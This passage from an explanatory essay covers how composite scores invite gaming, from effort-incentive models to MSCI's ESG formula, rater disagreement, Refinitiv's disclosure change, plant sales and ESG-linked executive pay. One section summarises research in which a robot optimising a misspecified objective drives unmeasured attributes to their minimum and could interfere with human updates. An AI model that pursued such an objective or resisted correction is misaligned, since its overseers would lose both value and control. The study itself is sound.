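One construction in their proofs reverses the classroom example. Suppose an hour of honest work raises either the safety score or the emissions score by 3 points, while an hour spent polishing a report raises both by 2. Raising both scores by 1.5 points then takes an hour of honest work, split evenly between the goals, but only 45 minutes of polishing. So no composite can get one supplier to work honestly on both goals, although a score for either goal alone would get honest work on that goal. A composite favours effort that raises several components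 at once, whether that effort is studying or polishing.

Using separate agents can help in the reversed case, much like the separate jobs in the 1991 paper. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) extend Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to several copies of one AI model, each with its own reward, whose outputs a designer then combines. They prove that combining can produce results that no single reward could get from one copy, for instance by merging narrow outputs into a broader one. Combining does not always help, and they work out the conditions under which it does. They also illustrate the mechanisms with a toy task in which language models compile lists of references.

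### One rule for many different agents

The classroom result assumes that the teacher knows how effort turns into points, that students optimise perfectly, and that they are all alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan list these limits, and the last one matters a great deal for a public score. One student might get 5 points an hour from cheating on the test and 3 from copying homework, and would study only if the test counted for between 33 and 40 per cent of the grade. Another might get 3 from cheating and 5 from copying, and would study only if the test counted for between 60 and 67 per cent. The teacher could get either one to study, but no single set of weights works for both. An index that covers thousands of companies has the same problem on a larger scale.

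*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes two other assumptions by allowing costs that are not proportional to effort and agents who do not fully know the rule. It also considers agents who want to pass a threshold with reasonably high probability, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's agents always want a higher score.

Thresholds can make matters worse. When there is a single pass-or-fail decision, an agent passes in whatever way takes the least effort. If real improvement takes more effort than gaming, the rule alone cannot induce it. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) describes this as a known result and lists subsidies among the usual remedies. It also shows that a series of harder stages with larger rewards can sometimes make real improvement worthwhile in the long run, even when gaming takes less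 effort per unit.

### What happens to the goals a score leaves out

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent neglects an unmeasured task. An optimiser that controls resources can also use up what is already there. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a person who cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them (J < L). The person wants more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. Each attribute also has a minimum.

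Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would increase the score, so the optimisation could not yet have converged.

This may not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the person's losses have no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or unacceptably bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Each further gain on the attributes in the objective is worth less, while the sacrifices continue.

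They illustrate this with a content feed whose value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, and none can fall below zero. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A robot told to maximise only revenue and engagement would end with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the fall comes whichever pair of attributes the robot optimises. A designer who checks only the first results will therefore conclude that the objective works. The floor of zero limits the loss in this example.

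The theorem covers only attributes that are missing from the objective entirely, so it doesn't show that adding them is enough. With constant costs, the supplier ignored safety at a weight of 0.8, just as it would have at zero. A small weight helps only when costs rise or returns diminish.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose having the robot hold every omitted attribute fixed, so that any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. But the designer left those attributes out because there were too many to list or measure, so it is hard to see how the robot could hold them all fixed.

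Alternatively, the person can check the state of the world at regular intervals and change the objective. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue before anyone reacts. The safest choice is then to switch it off at once. Improvement is guaranteed only if the robot wastes no resources, moves slowly compared with the person's checks, and does not interfere with the updates. The person should then target the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the feed example, the scarcest attributes always add the most, so the designer would push revenue and engagement only while they were below the other two.

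The hardest requirement to meet is that someone can see all the attributes at each check and knows what they are worth. For community well-being, meeting that requirement is most of the original problem. The best argument for the remedy is that it may still be easier to notice every few months that well-being has fallen than to write a formula for it.

The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises without limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves under different conditions that a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed, misspecified objective tends towards catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Restraining the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. A supplier with 20 units to spend is already restrained, which is one reason to expect it to do only modest damage.

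Finally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the attributes compete for resources, but some goals improve together. Good maintenance, for example, can prevent both injuries and leaks. Wang and Huang accept that work on a measured quality can benefit an unmeasured one, but say that this only weakens the distortion unless the two move together perfectly. In the supplier example, a safety point takes 5 units and a reporting point takes 1. With equal weights, the supplier would prefer to work on safety only if each safety point brought more than four reporting points with it.

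## What does an ESG rating measure?

A rating agency builds an ESG rating much as the purchasing company built its supplier score, but with far more inputs and several layers of averaging. Its customers are investors. By 2020, more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion in combined assets had committed to using ESG information, according to *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022). The meaning of the final letter or number depends on choices the agency makes at every layer.

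### From raw data to a letter

MSCI, an American index and data company, grades companies on a seven-step scale from AAA to CCC, using the method described in its *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024). In March 2026, MSCI replaced that version of the model with one that changed many details but kept the same basic steps.

MSCI starts with company reports, government and academic datasets, and media searches, and sorts this material into 33 "key issues", such as carbon emissions, data security and executive pay. It rates every company on the six governance issues. It picks between two and seven of the other 27 for each industry, according to how much environmental or social damage the industry causes. It can also add an issue for an individual company. Disney, for example, is one of the world's largest toy makers, so MSCI rates it on labour standards in its supply chain as well as on the usual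 issues for a film company.

A company gets an exposure score and a management score, both from 0 to 10, on each issue that poses a risk. The exposure score reflects what the company does and where it does it. Underground coal mines have 0.45 deaths per 1,000 employees and surface mines 0.13, so an underground mining company has higher exposure on health and safety. The management score reflects policies, programmes and past performance, and controversies such as spills and lawsuits can lower it by up to 5 points. A company that publishes no injury figures gets 3 out of 10 for that indicator, more than a company that publishes figures among the worst.

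The two scores then go into a formula:

Key issue score = 7 − (max(exposure, 2) − management)

The result cannot go below 0 or above 10. A company needs one more point of management to offset each extra point of exposure. A company with an exposure of 10 can't score above 7, however well it manages the risk, while one with an exposure of 2 or less gets a 5 even if it does nothing to manage the risk.

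An environmental or social issue usually makes up 5 to 30 per cent of an MSCI rating. MSCI gives an issue more weight if the industry does a lot of harm and the consequences are likely to affect companies soon. A high-impact, short-term issue gets three times the weight of a low-impact, long-term one. Governance always gets at least 33 per cent. The governance score starts at 10 and falls with each shortcoming.

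Here is how the sum might look for an invented mining company:

| | Weight | Exposure | Management | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | 25% | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Toxic emissions and waste | 22% | 8 | 6 | 5 | 1.10 |
| Carbon emissions | 20% | 6 | 6 | 7 | 1.40 |
| Governance | 33% | – | – | 6 | 1.98 |
| Weighted average | | | | | 5.48 |

The company manages all three risks equally well, so the differences between its first three scores come entirely from exposure. In the average, better management of one risk can also offset worse management of another. If health and safety management fell by one point, the average would fall by 0.25, and an improvement of 1.25 points in carbon management would restore it.

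In the last step, MSCI adjusts the 5.48 for the company's industry. It sets a minimum and a maximum benchmark based on industry peers' scores, rescales the average so that these benchmarks become 0 and 10, and divides that scale into seven equal bands, one for each grade. If the industry's benchmarks were 3.5 and 6.5, the company would get (5.48 − 3.5) / (6.5 − 3.5) × 10 = 6.6, which is an A. With benchmarks of 4.5 and 7.5, it would get 3.3, which is a BB, two grades lower.

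MSCI revised these benchmarks for 17 industries in July 2025 alone, according to its *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026), so a company's grade can change because its rivals have changed. MSCI has also changed the weights. The average weight on corporate governance rose from 6 to 12 per cent in 2014 and to 22 per cent in 2015. Since November 2020, governance as a whole, which now includes business ethics and tax, has had a minimum weight of 33 per cent. A company's 2013 and 2021 grades are therefore based on different weights.

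The 2026 version introduced separate weights for individual indicators, which had previously counted equally within each category. It also added a buffer of 0.1 points around each grade boundary, so a tiny change in the score no longer changes the letter. Responsible Investor reported the update under the headline *MSCI ESG scores to change for 37 percent of issuers*. A company's score could change even if its business had not.

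### Relative grades and two kinds of materiality

Because MSCI grades within industries, an oil company can get an AA while a software company gets a BB, even if the oil company does more damage. The AA means that the oil company compares well with other oil companies on the issues MSCI chose for their industry.

The grade also depends on whose losses count. Financial materiality concerns what environmental and social problems could cost the company, while impact materiality concerns the company's effects on the environment and other people. An assessment that covers both follows "double materiality". For example, a bottling plant in a dry region faces a financial risk if its wells run out. Drilling deeper can reduce that risk, but it may worsen the plant's impact by leaving neighbouring farms without water.

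MSCI rates companies on ESG risks and opportunities, which it defines as issues that may bring the company financial losses or benefits. It uses the harm an industry does to choose and weight these issues, but a company's own score depends on the risk to the company. Analysts can propose leaving a controversy out of the management score if the company has dealt with it and it is unlikely to cause trouble in future, even though the people it harmed may be no better off.

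Other agencies have made different choices. Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) also concern the company's economic value, but they add up the unmanaged risk on each issue, and the total is meant to be comparable between industries. ISS STOXX scores companies against absolute expectations and reports their rank among industry peers separately. The three agencies could therefore rate the same company differently even if they agreed on every fact about it.

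### Why Tesla left the S&P 500 ESG Index

In May 2022, S&P Dow Jones Indices announced that it had removed Tesla, the best-known maker of electric cars, from its S&P 500 ESG Index. The index, which is meant to hold responsible companies, still included the oil company ExxonMobil. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called ESG a scam.

Margaret Dorn, who ran the provider's ESG indices in North America, explained the decision in a blog post. The index leaves out companies whose ESG scores fall in the bottom quarter of their global industry group. Tesla's score had stayed fairly stable, but the company had slipped into the bottom quarter among carmakers. Dorn pointed to lower marks for low-carbon strategy and codes of business conduct. She also cited claims of racial discrimination and poor working conditions at the company's factory in Fremont, California, and Tesla's handling of a federal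 investigation into deaths and injuries linked to its Autopilot system.

Every step of this is defensible. Exxon and Tesla each only had to do better than the weakest companies in their own industry. Any credit Tesla earned for replacing petrol cars was one part of a sum, so weak marks elsewhere could cancel it. The people who were surprised probably thought the index listed the companies that do most for the climate. A weighted sum would also let a carmaker offset any treatment of its workers by selling enough electric cars, which would have been a stranger result.

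### How much do raters disagree?

Berg and colleagues compared six raters: MSCI, Sustainalytics, S&P Global, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv and KLD, an older rater whose data academics had used the most. They obtained the ratings and all 709 underlying indicators, and worked mainly with the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014.

The correlation between two raters' overall scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. Raters agreed most on the environment, with an average correlation of 0.53, followed by 0.42 for social issues and 0.30 for governance. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters, was 0.55, below the minimum of 0.667 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. Some companies in Sustainalytics's top 10 per cent were below average according to other raters.

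The sample is old, and it contains better performers than the raters' full lists. The researchers repeated the analysis for 2017 without KLD and got very similar results, but MSCI alone has introduced three major versions of its model since 2014, so today's correlations could be somewhat higher or lower. In a later piece, also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) still cites the original breakdown of the disagreement and expects the ratings to keep diverging.

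### Scope, measurement and weight

Raters can disagree because they include different things (scope), because they assess the same thing differently (measurement), or because they give it a different share of the total (weight). Supplier A, with 90 for safety and 30 for low emissions, shows how hard it is to tell these apart from outside. Suppose one rater gives it 60, and consider three others:

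| Rater | Safety | Emissions | Lobbying | Weights | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 30 | – | Equal | 60 |
| Different scope | 90 | 30 | 0 | Equal | 40 |
| Different measurement | 50 | 30 | – | Equal | 40 |
| Different weights | 90 | 30 | – | 1/6 and 5/6 | 40 |

The second rater also looks at lobbying, where A does badly. The third measures safety by court cases that injured workers bring, while the first counts injuries. The last uses the same data as the first but gives emissions more weight. An investor who sees only a 60 and a 40 can't tell which of these differences explains the gap.

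To separate the sources in real ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators into 64 common categories. They created a category whenever at least two raters had indicators for the same attribute, and left indicators that only one rater used ungrouped. The "Water" category, for instance, holds eleven indicators, including Refinitiv's on water recycling and MSCI's on managing water stress. Only ten of the 64 categories had indicators from all six raters, among them health and safety, energy and supply chains. Some raters had no indicators on taxes.

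The researchers then averaged each rater's indicators within a category and estimated the weights by regressing the rater's overall score on its category scores, allowing no negative weights. This linear sum explained 79 per cent of the variance in MSCI's ratings and between 90 and 99 per cent for the other raters. More flexible methods, such as neural networks, did no better. Expressing every rating in the same categories let the researchers break down the divergence between raters. Measurement accounted for 56 per cent of it, scope for 38 per cent and weight for 6 per cent.

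Some of the measurement differences are hard to excuse. Whether a company has signed the UN Global Compact, a set of voluntary principles for business, is a matter of public record, yet the correlation between raters was 0.92. Whether the same person is both chair and chief executive should be just as clear, but the correlation was 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG were negatively correlated, so companies that scored higher with one tended to score lower with the other.

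Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Signal in the Noise* that carbon emissions are not much easier to measure, even though they come in tonnes. In one widely used dataset, 80 per cent of the figures for emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy are estimates, as are about 95 per cent of those for the rest of the supply chain. They also imagine a town that runs entirely on a small hydroelectric plant. Amazon opens a data centre nearby and buys all the plant's power, so the town switches to electricity from a coal plant. Amazon reports zero emissions for the site, even though the town uses coal power only because the data centre took its hydroelectric supply.

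The split between measurement and scope depends on how narrow the categories are. "Supply chain" contains 21 indicators from Sustainalytics and three from S&P Global, and these surely don't all describe the same thing. Narrower categories would move some of the 56 per cent attributed to measurement into scope. If only identical indicators could share a category, the raters would have no categories in common and scope would explain all of the disagreement. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this, and they got consistent results when they tested 26 broader categories from an accounting standards body. The exact figures are therefore less certain than the finding that weights contribute little.

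### What the 6 per cent means

If all six raters adopted the same weights for the categories they share, most of the disagreement would remain, even though their weights differ widely. The three most important categories for KLD were climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while for Moody's ESG they were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

Weights matter only when a company does much better in some categories than in others. Supplier B, with 58 for both safety and emissions, gets 58 under any weights that add up to 1. If companies that score well in one category usually score well in the rest, very different weights will give similar rankings, as they did in the 2009 Human Development Index. Changing what goes into the categories can still change the rankings a lot.

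The 6 per cent understates how much raters differ about what is important. Leaving lobbying out of a rating has the same effect as including it with a weight of zero, so scope and weight both reflect judgements about what should count. Together they make up 44 per cent of the divergence. But raters can't resolve the scope part by agreeing on weights, because a rater with no data on lobbying has no score to weight. Either that rater would have to collect the data or the others would have to drop the category.

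Nor does the figure mean that weights are unimportant to the companies being rated. It describes differences between raters, and within any single rating the weights still set the exchange rates that a company responds to. (Whether companies do more than respond honestly is a question for the evidence on gaming.)

### The rater effect

Measurement errors would be less of a problem if they were random. If a rater's errors in 25 equally weighted categories are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points each, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only 10 / √25 = 2 points. Composite scores have an advantage when errors cancel this way, which may be one reason why raters' scores correlate at 0.53 on the environment as a whole but only at 0.36 on water and 0.38 on energy.

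Some errors do not cancel when category scores are averaged. Berg and colleagues found that a company with a high score from a rater in one category was more likely to get high scores from that rater in the others. They call this the rater effect, or halo effect. After they controlled for overall differences between companies and between categories, the combination of rater and company still explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. If a rater's good opinion of a company adds 5 points to its score in each of the 25 categories, it also adds 5 points to the average, and adding more categories will not remove it.

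This may happen because analysts who admire a company give it the benefit of the doubt in every category, but the finding doesn't prove that. The researchers suggest that the way agencies organise their work could be responsible, and rules about missing data might produce a similar pattern. A company that publishes very little would get low scores in every category from a rater that counts missing data as failure, and middling scores from one that fills the gaps with industry averages. Whatever the cause, the category scores are less independent than they look, so an investor who uses them to check the same rater's high overall rating isn't getting a fully independent check.

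### Should there be one standard rating?

Raters reply that they are not all trying to measure the same thing. Responding to a critical working paper, MSCI presented its distinctive method as a competitive advantage. It cited research that found its ratings among the least correlated with those of other agencies, and pointed to its focus on financial risk, its industry-relative scores and the large part exposure plays in them. This is a reasonable defence of much of the scope divergence, though not of disagreements over facts such as who chairs the board. Roughly half of MSCI's indicators in the 2014 data had no counterpart at any other rater, mostly because they measured exposure.

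Berg also notes that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. Credit ratings can be checked against whether borrowers repay or default, but no comparable event shows whether a company deserved an A for its environmental, social and governance record.

*The Signal in the Noise*, which the three researchers wrote with Jason Jay, nevertheless defends the ratings as informative. Berg and colleagues used the scores of up to seven other agencies to predict each agency's score, and kept only the part that the others could predict. By this method, noise made up more than 60 per cent of a score. Once they had removed it, the relationship between ESG scores and stock returns more than doubled and became statistically significant. The scores must therefore have something in common. But the method assumes that every rater imperfectly observes one true ESG performance, which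 is hard to reconcile with the defence that raters answer different questions. It may remove some legitimate differences of purpose as noise. A link with stock returns is also weak evidence of a company's effect on the world.

The same essay opposes standardised ratings because a fixed formula would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and leave raters with no reason to improve it. A formula would also have to settle which issues matter most, and people disagree about that. Suppose one investor ranks climate first, then discrimination, then biodiversity. A second ranks discrimination first, then biodiversity, then climate, and a third ranks biodiversity first, then climate, then discrimination. Two of the three prefer climate to discrimination, two prefer discrimination to biodiversity, and two prefer biodiversity to climate, so a majority vote can't put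 the issues in order even though each investor is consistent. A standard formula is still possible, since people can accept a compromise that nobody would have chosen, but no formula would simply express what investors want.

Berg and colleagues propose standardising what companies disclose, so that raters disagree about interpretation rather than facts. They also want raters to be more open about their methods and to report scores in a common set of categories, which would make it easier to compare raters or switch between them.

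The essay's last objection is to adding the scores together. Suppose a company scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, an average of 40. It could treat women worse and LGBTQ+ people a little better and keep its 40, a trade that most people would find unacceptable. The essay gives this as a reason not to fix one formula before anyone has found a better one. But the objection applies just as much to the raters' own formulas, since a linear sum reproduced all six ratings in the 2014 data fairly well. Competition between raters gives investors a choice of weights, but each of those sums still permits such a trade.

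## Do companies game their ESG ratings?

A company's ESG rating can rise because the company behaves better, publishes more about what it already does, or moves the harm to where the rater doesn't measure it. Suppose a company owns two plants that release 80 and 20 tonnes of toxic chemicals a year, and has never published a figure for either.

| What the company does | Releases a rater sees | Actual releases |
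|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No figure | 100 tonnes |
| Publishes its figures | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Publishes, and halves releases at the larger plant | 60 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
| Publishes, and sells the larger plant | 20 tonnes | 100 tonnes |

The sale produces the best-looking figure without any reduction. Publication alone is harder to classify. If a rater had marked the company down for missing data, the new rating is more accurate. Writing a policy to earn points and then changing nothing else looks more like gaming.

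### Half marks for saying nothing

Until April 2020, the rating agency Refinitiv (now part of the London Stock Exchange Group) gave half marks for any yes-or-no question that a company's public documents left unanswered. For example, a company scored 1 if it reported having a water efficiency policy, 0 if it reported having none and 0.5 if it didn't say. A company without a policy therefore scored higher by not disclosing that. Under the new formula, an unanswered question also scores 0.

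Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024), in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, used this change to see how companies react to a sudden drop in their scores. They downloaded ratings for the same companies and the same financial year in February and September 2020, so the differences came from the method. Of 6,149 companies, 86 per cent lost points. The average score fell by 7.8 points on a scale of 100, and the largest losses were around 25 points.

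By 2023, companies that had lost more points had also improved more, by about 2.6 points for every 10 lost. Nearly all of this extra improvement came from companies whose scores had fallen. The steps they took were mostly administrative. Among companies that had lost more than 10 points, the share with a sustainability report rose from about 40 per cent to over 80 per cent within two years, and the share with a board sustainability committee rose from under 40 per cent to 60 per cent by 2022. A company's score was almost 10 points higher after it introduced a report and about 7 points higher after it set up a committee.

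However, the companies that cut carbon emissions per unit of revenue the most were those whose scores the new formula had raised. They already reported well, but in 2022 they still emitted more per unit of revenue than the other companies had in 2018. Kiesel and Schnitzler suggest that the companies with new reports and committees may need more time before their emissions fall.

The study cannot show that the new formula caused the extra reporting. The companies that stood to lose most were already catching up in the 2019 data, which predate the change, and the trend did not steepen in 2020. In scores from another agency, S&P Global, the catching-up began only in 2020, so an effect remains possible. Even if the formula did cause the extra reporting, Refinitiv had changed it to get more disclosure, and a company that responds by publishing a report has deceived nobody. The old formula encouraged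 a clearer case of gaming, in which a company with something to hide left the answer blank. Even now a company gains nothing by admitting that it has no policy, since a no and a blank both get 0.

### Selling the polluting plant

In *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied companies that move pollution elsewhere by selling the plants that produce it. They matched 888 sales of polluting industrial plants between 2000 and 2020 with the US Environmental Protection Agency's records of toxic releases. They also built an index of the environmental pressure on each company, using factors such as coverage by ESG raters, pension fund holdings and recent environmental incidents. When this index rose by one standard deviation, companies became 54 per cent more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9 to 31 per cent more likely to close one or work to reduce its pollution.

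The sold plants polluted as much under their new owners as before. In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues compared them with plants in the same state and industry that were never sold, and found no difference in how releases changed or in efforts to reduce them. Releases did not fall at the buyers' and sellers' other plants either. The sold plants stayed open as long as the comparison plants, so the sellers were not just getting rid of sites that were about to close.

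The draft also estimates that its tests could have detected a change of 2 to 3 per cent of a standard deviation. That is a large change for a typical plant, because releases are very unevenly distributed. Plants release an average of 16,893 pounds of a given chemical in a year, but the median is 483. A standard deviation is always at least as large as the gap between mean and median, so 2 to 3 per cent of it is at least 330 to 490 pounds, roughly the median plant's whole annual release. The study is therefore better at ruling out a fall in total releases than a fall at small plants.

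Buyers faced less pressure than sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held and 4.7 points less likely to have an ESG rating. Many were already suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners of the seller, or became so after the sale, which would let the seller keep using the plant's output without owning the plant.

After a sale, the seller's environmental rating rose by 160 per cent on average and its overall rating by 103 per cent. These percentages look large because the average score was close to zero. The main ratings came from KLD, and the researchers scored each company by subtracting its weaknesses from its strengths. In the draft, the environmental score rose by about 0.22 points from a sample average of 0.15, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. That is still a substantial gain for a change that reduced no pollution. In the draft, ratings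 showed no such rise after sales of non-polluting assets, so selling assets in general is unlikely to explain the effect.

However, the sales were not random, so the study cannot show what owners would have done with their plants if they had been unable to sell them. Duchin and colleagues also acknowledge that pressure to sell may eventually lower the price of dirty plants and lead companies to build fewer of them. They found no sign of this in their data, but the effect could take longer to appear.

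They recommend that raters count pollution along a company's whole supply chain. A company that sold a plant but kept buying from it would then still have some of the plant's pollution counted in its score. This remedy is sensible but hard to apply while nearly all published figures for supply-chain carbon emissions are estimates.

### What 417 accusations can show

*What you see is not what you get* (Kathan, Utz and colleagues, 2025) found that companies with high ESG ratings faced more accusations of greenwashing, which means making a company look greener than it is. One might expect them to face fewer if ratings rewarded good conduct. The study looked at companies in the STOXX Europe 600, a stock index that covers most of the European market by value. Because the index's membership changes, the sample includes 848 companies and 5,888 company-years (one company in one year). Research assistants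 searched the web, campaign groups' sites and social media for accusations from 2015 to 2023 and kept 417 cases. Four other researchers graded the severity of each one.

| LSEG ESG score | Company-years | Greenwashing cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1,466 | 23 | 1.6% |
| Second quarter | 1,466 | 38 | 2.6% |
| Third quarter | 1,468 | 109 | 7.4% |
| Highest quarter | 1,462 | 246 | 16.8% |

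Size explains part of this. Within the highest-scoring quarter, the smallest companies had 7 cases and the largest had 138. Campaigners and journalists watch famous companies, and large companies tend to have higher ESG scores. Kathan and colleagues divided the companies by size, but only within each score group, so the "largest" companies in the lowest quarter may be much smaller than the largest in the highest. Size could therefore still explain part of the link between scores and accusations.

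The cases counted are also accusations, not findings of guilt. On the severity scale, 75 per cent means an accusation is not fully substantiated, and the average case scored about 70. But many cases never become public. Mirova's *What You See Is Not What You Get*, an asset manager's summary of the study, points to a bias towards English-language coverage and concludes that the count almost certainly understates how common greenwashing is.

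The researchers also separated "apparent" environmental performance, such as emissions targets and water policies, from "real" performance, such as emissions per unit of revenue and incidents reported in the news. LSEG's ESG score had a correlation of 0.57 with apparent performance and −0.26 with real performance. Between 2015 and 2023, average apparent performance rose by about 40 per cent while real performance stayed flat.

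These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. LSEG's ESG score draws on the same database as the items that make up apparent performance, so some positive correlation is almost automatic. Real performance includes counts of press incidents, which are higher for large companies, and one incident category is misleading communication. The correlations with Bloomberg's ESG score don't have the shared-database problem and are smaller, at 0.38 and −0.18. They still suggest that promises raise a score more reliably than results do.

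Many studies measure greenwashing by subtracting a company's ESG score from its disclosure score, on the theory that a company that discloses a lot but performs badly is greenwashing. Kathan and colleagues also found reason to be cautious about these studies. When they sorted company-years by one version of the measure, the quarter with the highest supposed risk contained 98 of the 391 known cases, or 25 per cent, which is about what a random quarter would contain.

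### Paying executives for the score

A manager has more reason to study a rating's formula when a bonus depends on it. Three quarters of the companies in the S&P 500 now use ESG measures in their incentive plans, according to Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2025), in *Executive Compensation with Environmental and Social Performance*. They model a manager who decides how much to spend, y, on a social goal such as worker safety:

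benefit = ηy, score = γy, cost to profits = θy²

Here η (eta) is how much good a unit of spending does, and γ (gamma) is how much it raises the score. Their difference is the measure's bias. Nobody observes η, but the manager learns γ before deciding how much to spend, because a manager who runs the company and knows the formula can predict what will move the score.

Suppose the real benefit η is 1 on average, and η and the bias have equal variances. If γ turns out to be 2, about half of the excess over 1 is probably bias, so the best estimate of the real benefit is 1.5. If γ is 0.2, the best estimate is 0.6. We can choose units so that the board's preferred spending equals this estimate. If the manager's pay weights the score against profits as the board weights real benefit against profits, the manager will spend 2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Even when all its reported figures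 are true, the company overspends where points are easy to get and underspends where they are hard to get.

A manager who could not predict γ would spend 1 every time, which is the best anyone could do without that knowledge. So in this model an inaccurate measure does harm only when the manager knows which way it is wrong.

The board's answer is to make pay depend less on the score. Their formula for the best pay rate can be simplified to the rate for a manager who cannot predict the bias, multiplied by

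(m² + v) / (m² + v + b)

where m is the average of η, v is its variance and b is the variance of the bias. With all three equal to 1, the rate falls to two thirds of what it would otherwise be. If b is 4, it falls to one third.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet also find that the board should tie pay to the score only if it wants more social spending than would maximise the share price. When investors already pay more for responsible companies, a manager who owns shares has a reason to spend on social goals without a bonus. Weak ESG incentives may therefore be the choice of a sincere board that knows its manager can game the score, rather than window dressing.

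### Why disagreement among raters can help

Low correlations between raters can make a bonus tied to their average score harder to game, even though they look like a defect to investors. Suppose a safety certificate would raise a company's score by 9 points with one rater and do nothing with two others, while safer machines at the same cost would add 4 points with all three. A manager paid on the first rater's score would buy the certificate. If pay depends on the average of the three, the machines are the better choice, because they add 4 points and the certificate adds 3.

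In the model, if N raters have independent biases, each with variance b, the variance of their average bias is b/N. Four raters with a bias variance of 4 each are therefore as good as one with a variance of 1, and the best pay rate rises from one third back to two thirds. The distortion shrinks toward zero as N grows.

Replacing several ratings with one official rating reverses this. Chaigneau and Sahuguet calculate that a single score replacing N independent ones must be more than N times as precise, where precision is one divided by the variance of the bias. If six raters each have a bias with a standard deviation of 10 points, the bias of their average has a standard deviation of about 4, and the official score's would have to be lower. In Smith School of Business' *The Hidden Risk in ESG Harmonization*, Chaigneau applies the argument to recent regulation, including global disclosure standards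 that around 40 jurisdictions have adopted or are moving towards. The argument fits a common rating formula better than disclosure standards, because companies can all report injuries in the same way while raters still disagree about how many points to deduct for them.

Adding another rating doesn't always help. Even a poor new rating contains some information, so investors use it and it affects the share price. If the board leaves it out of the bonus formula, it still affects the value of the manager's shares. The manager's incentives get worse if the new rating is much noisier than the old one and tends to be wrong in the same direction. In one numerical example, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two biases, a second rating does harm if the standard deviation of its bias is more than about a third higher than the first's. With a correlation of 0.27, it has to be about two thirds higher.

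The argument depends on the raters' biases being independent, and the evidence on companies' behaviour suggests they may not be. Companies that Refinitiv had marked down improved their scores at S&P Global too, and new sustainability reports played a large part in both improvements. Duchin and colleagues found similar gains from selling a plant when they added Refinitiv's and MSCI's ratings to KLD's. Chaigneau and Sahuguet treat the average correlation of 0.54 between ratings as an upper limit on how closely the biases move together. But managers choose which actions to take, and the most attractive are those that fool every rater at once. Having several raters is therefore a poor defence against a blind spot they all share, although it works well against companies exploiting the quirks of one formula.

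It also matters who chooses the ratings. Chaigneau and Sahuguet mention that in a badly governed company, managers could pick whichever measure makes them look best. To benefit from disagreement among raters, a board would have to fix the list of raters in advance and use all of them.

### What boards have done with pay

*ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation* (Agarwal, Gómez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Centre for Financial Research in Cologne, covers the contracts of 5,671 executives at 735 American companies from 2008 to 2023. For each ordinary financial target in a contract, such as earnings or sales, it estimates how much the executive's expected pay from that target would change if the share price rose by 1 per cent. The average was $23,560, and it fell by about $4,600, or 20 per cent, after companies added ESG targets.

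The drop grew with the number of ESG targets, to about $7,200 for two or three and $8,400 for four or more. Targets without a clearly stated threshold and payout reduced the financial incentive, while clearly measurable ones made no significant difference. Financial incentives went back up when companies removed ESG targets. Adding another financial target did not produce a similar drop.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as good contract design. It is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of paying less for what is easy to measure. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita take a less favourable view, that vague ESG targets are a way to give executives money they haven't earned. Total pay did not change when companies introduced ESG targets, which counts against that view, at least as an explanation of the typical contract.

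It is much less clear whether the new targets improved conduct. Agarwal and colleagues found that larger cuts in financial incentives were associated with better ESG ratings, but a cut of one standard deviation was associated with a rating only 0.93 points higher, when the average was 60.3. ESG ratings are also an odd way to check whether executives are gaming ESG targets. Carbon emissions are a better test, and Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier international research in which companies with ESG-linked pay also reduced their emissions. However, companies choose whether to adopt such pay, and those already planning to cut emissions may be the most willing to do so.

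### How much of this is deliberate?

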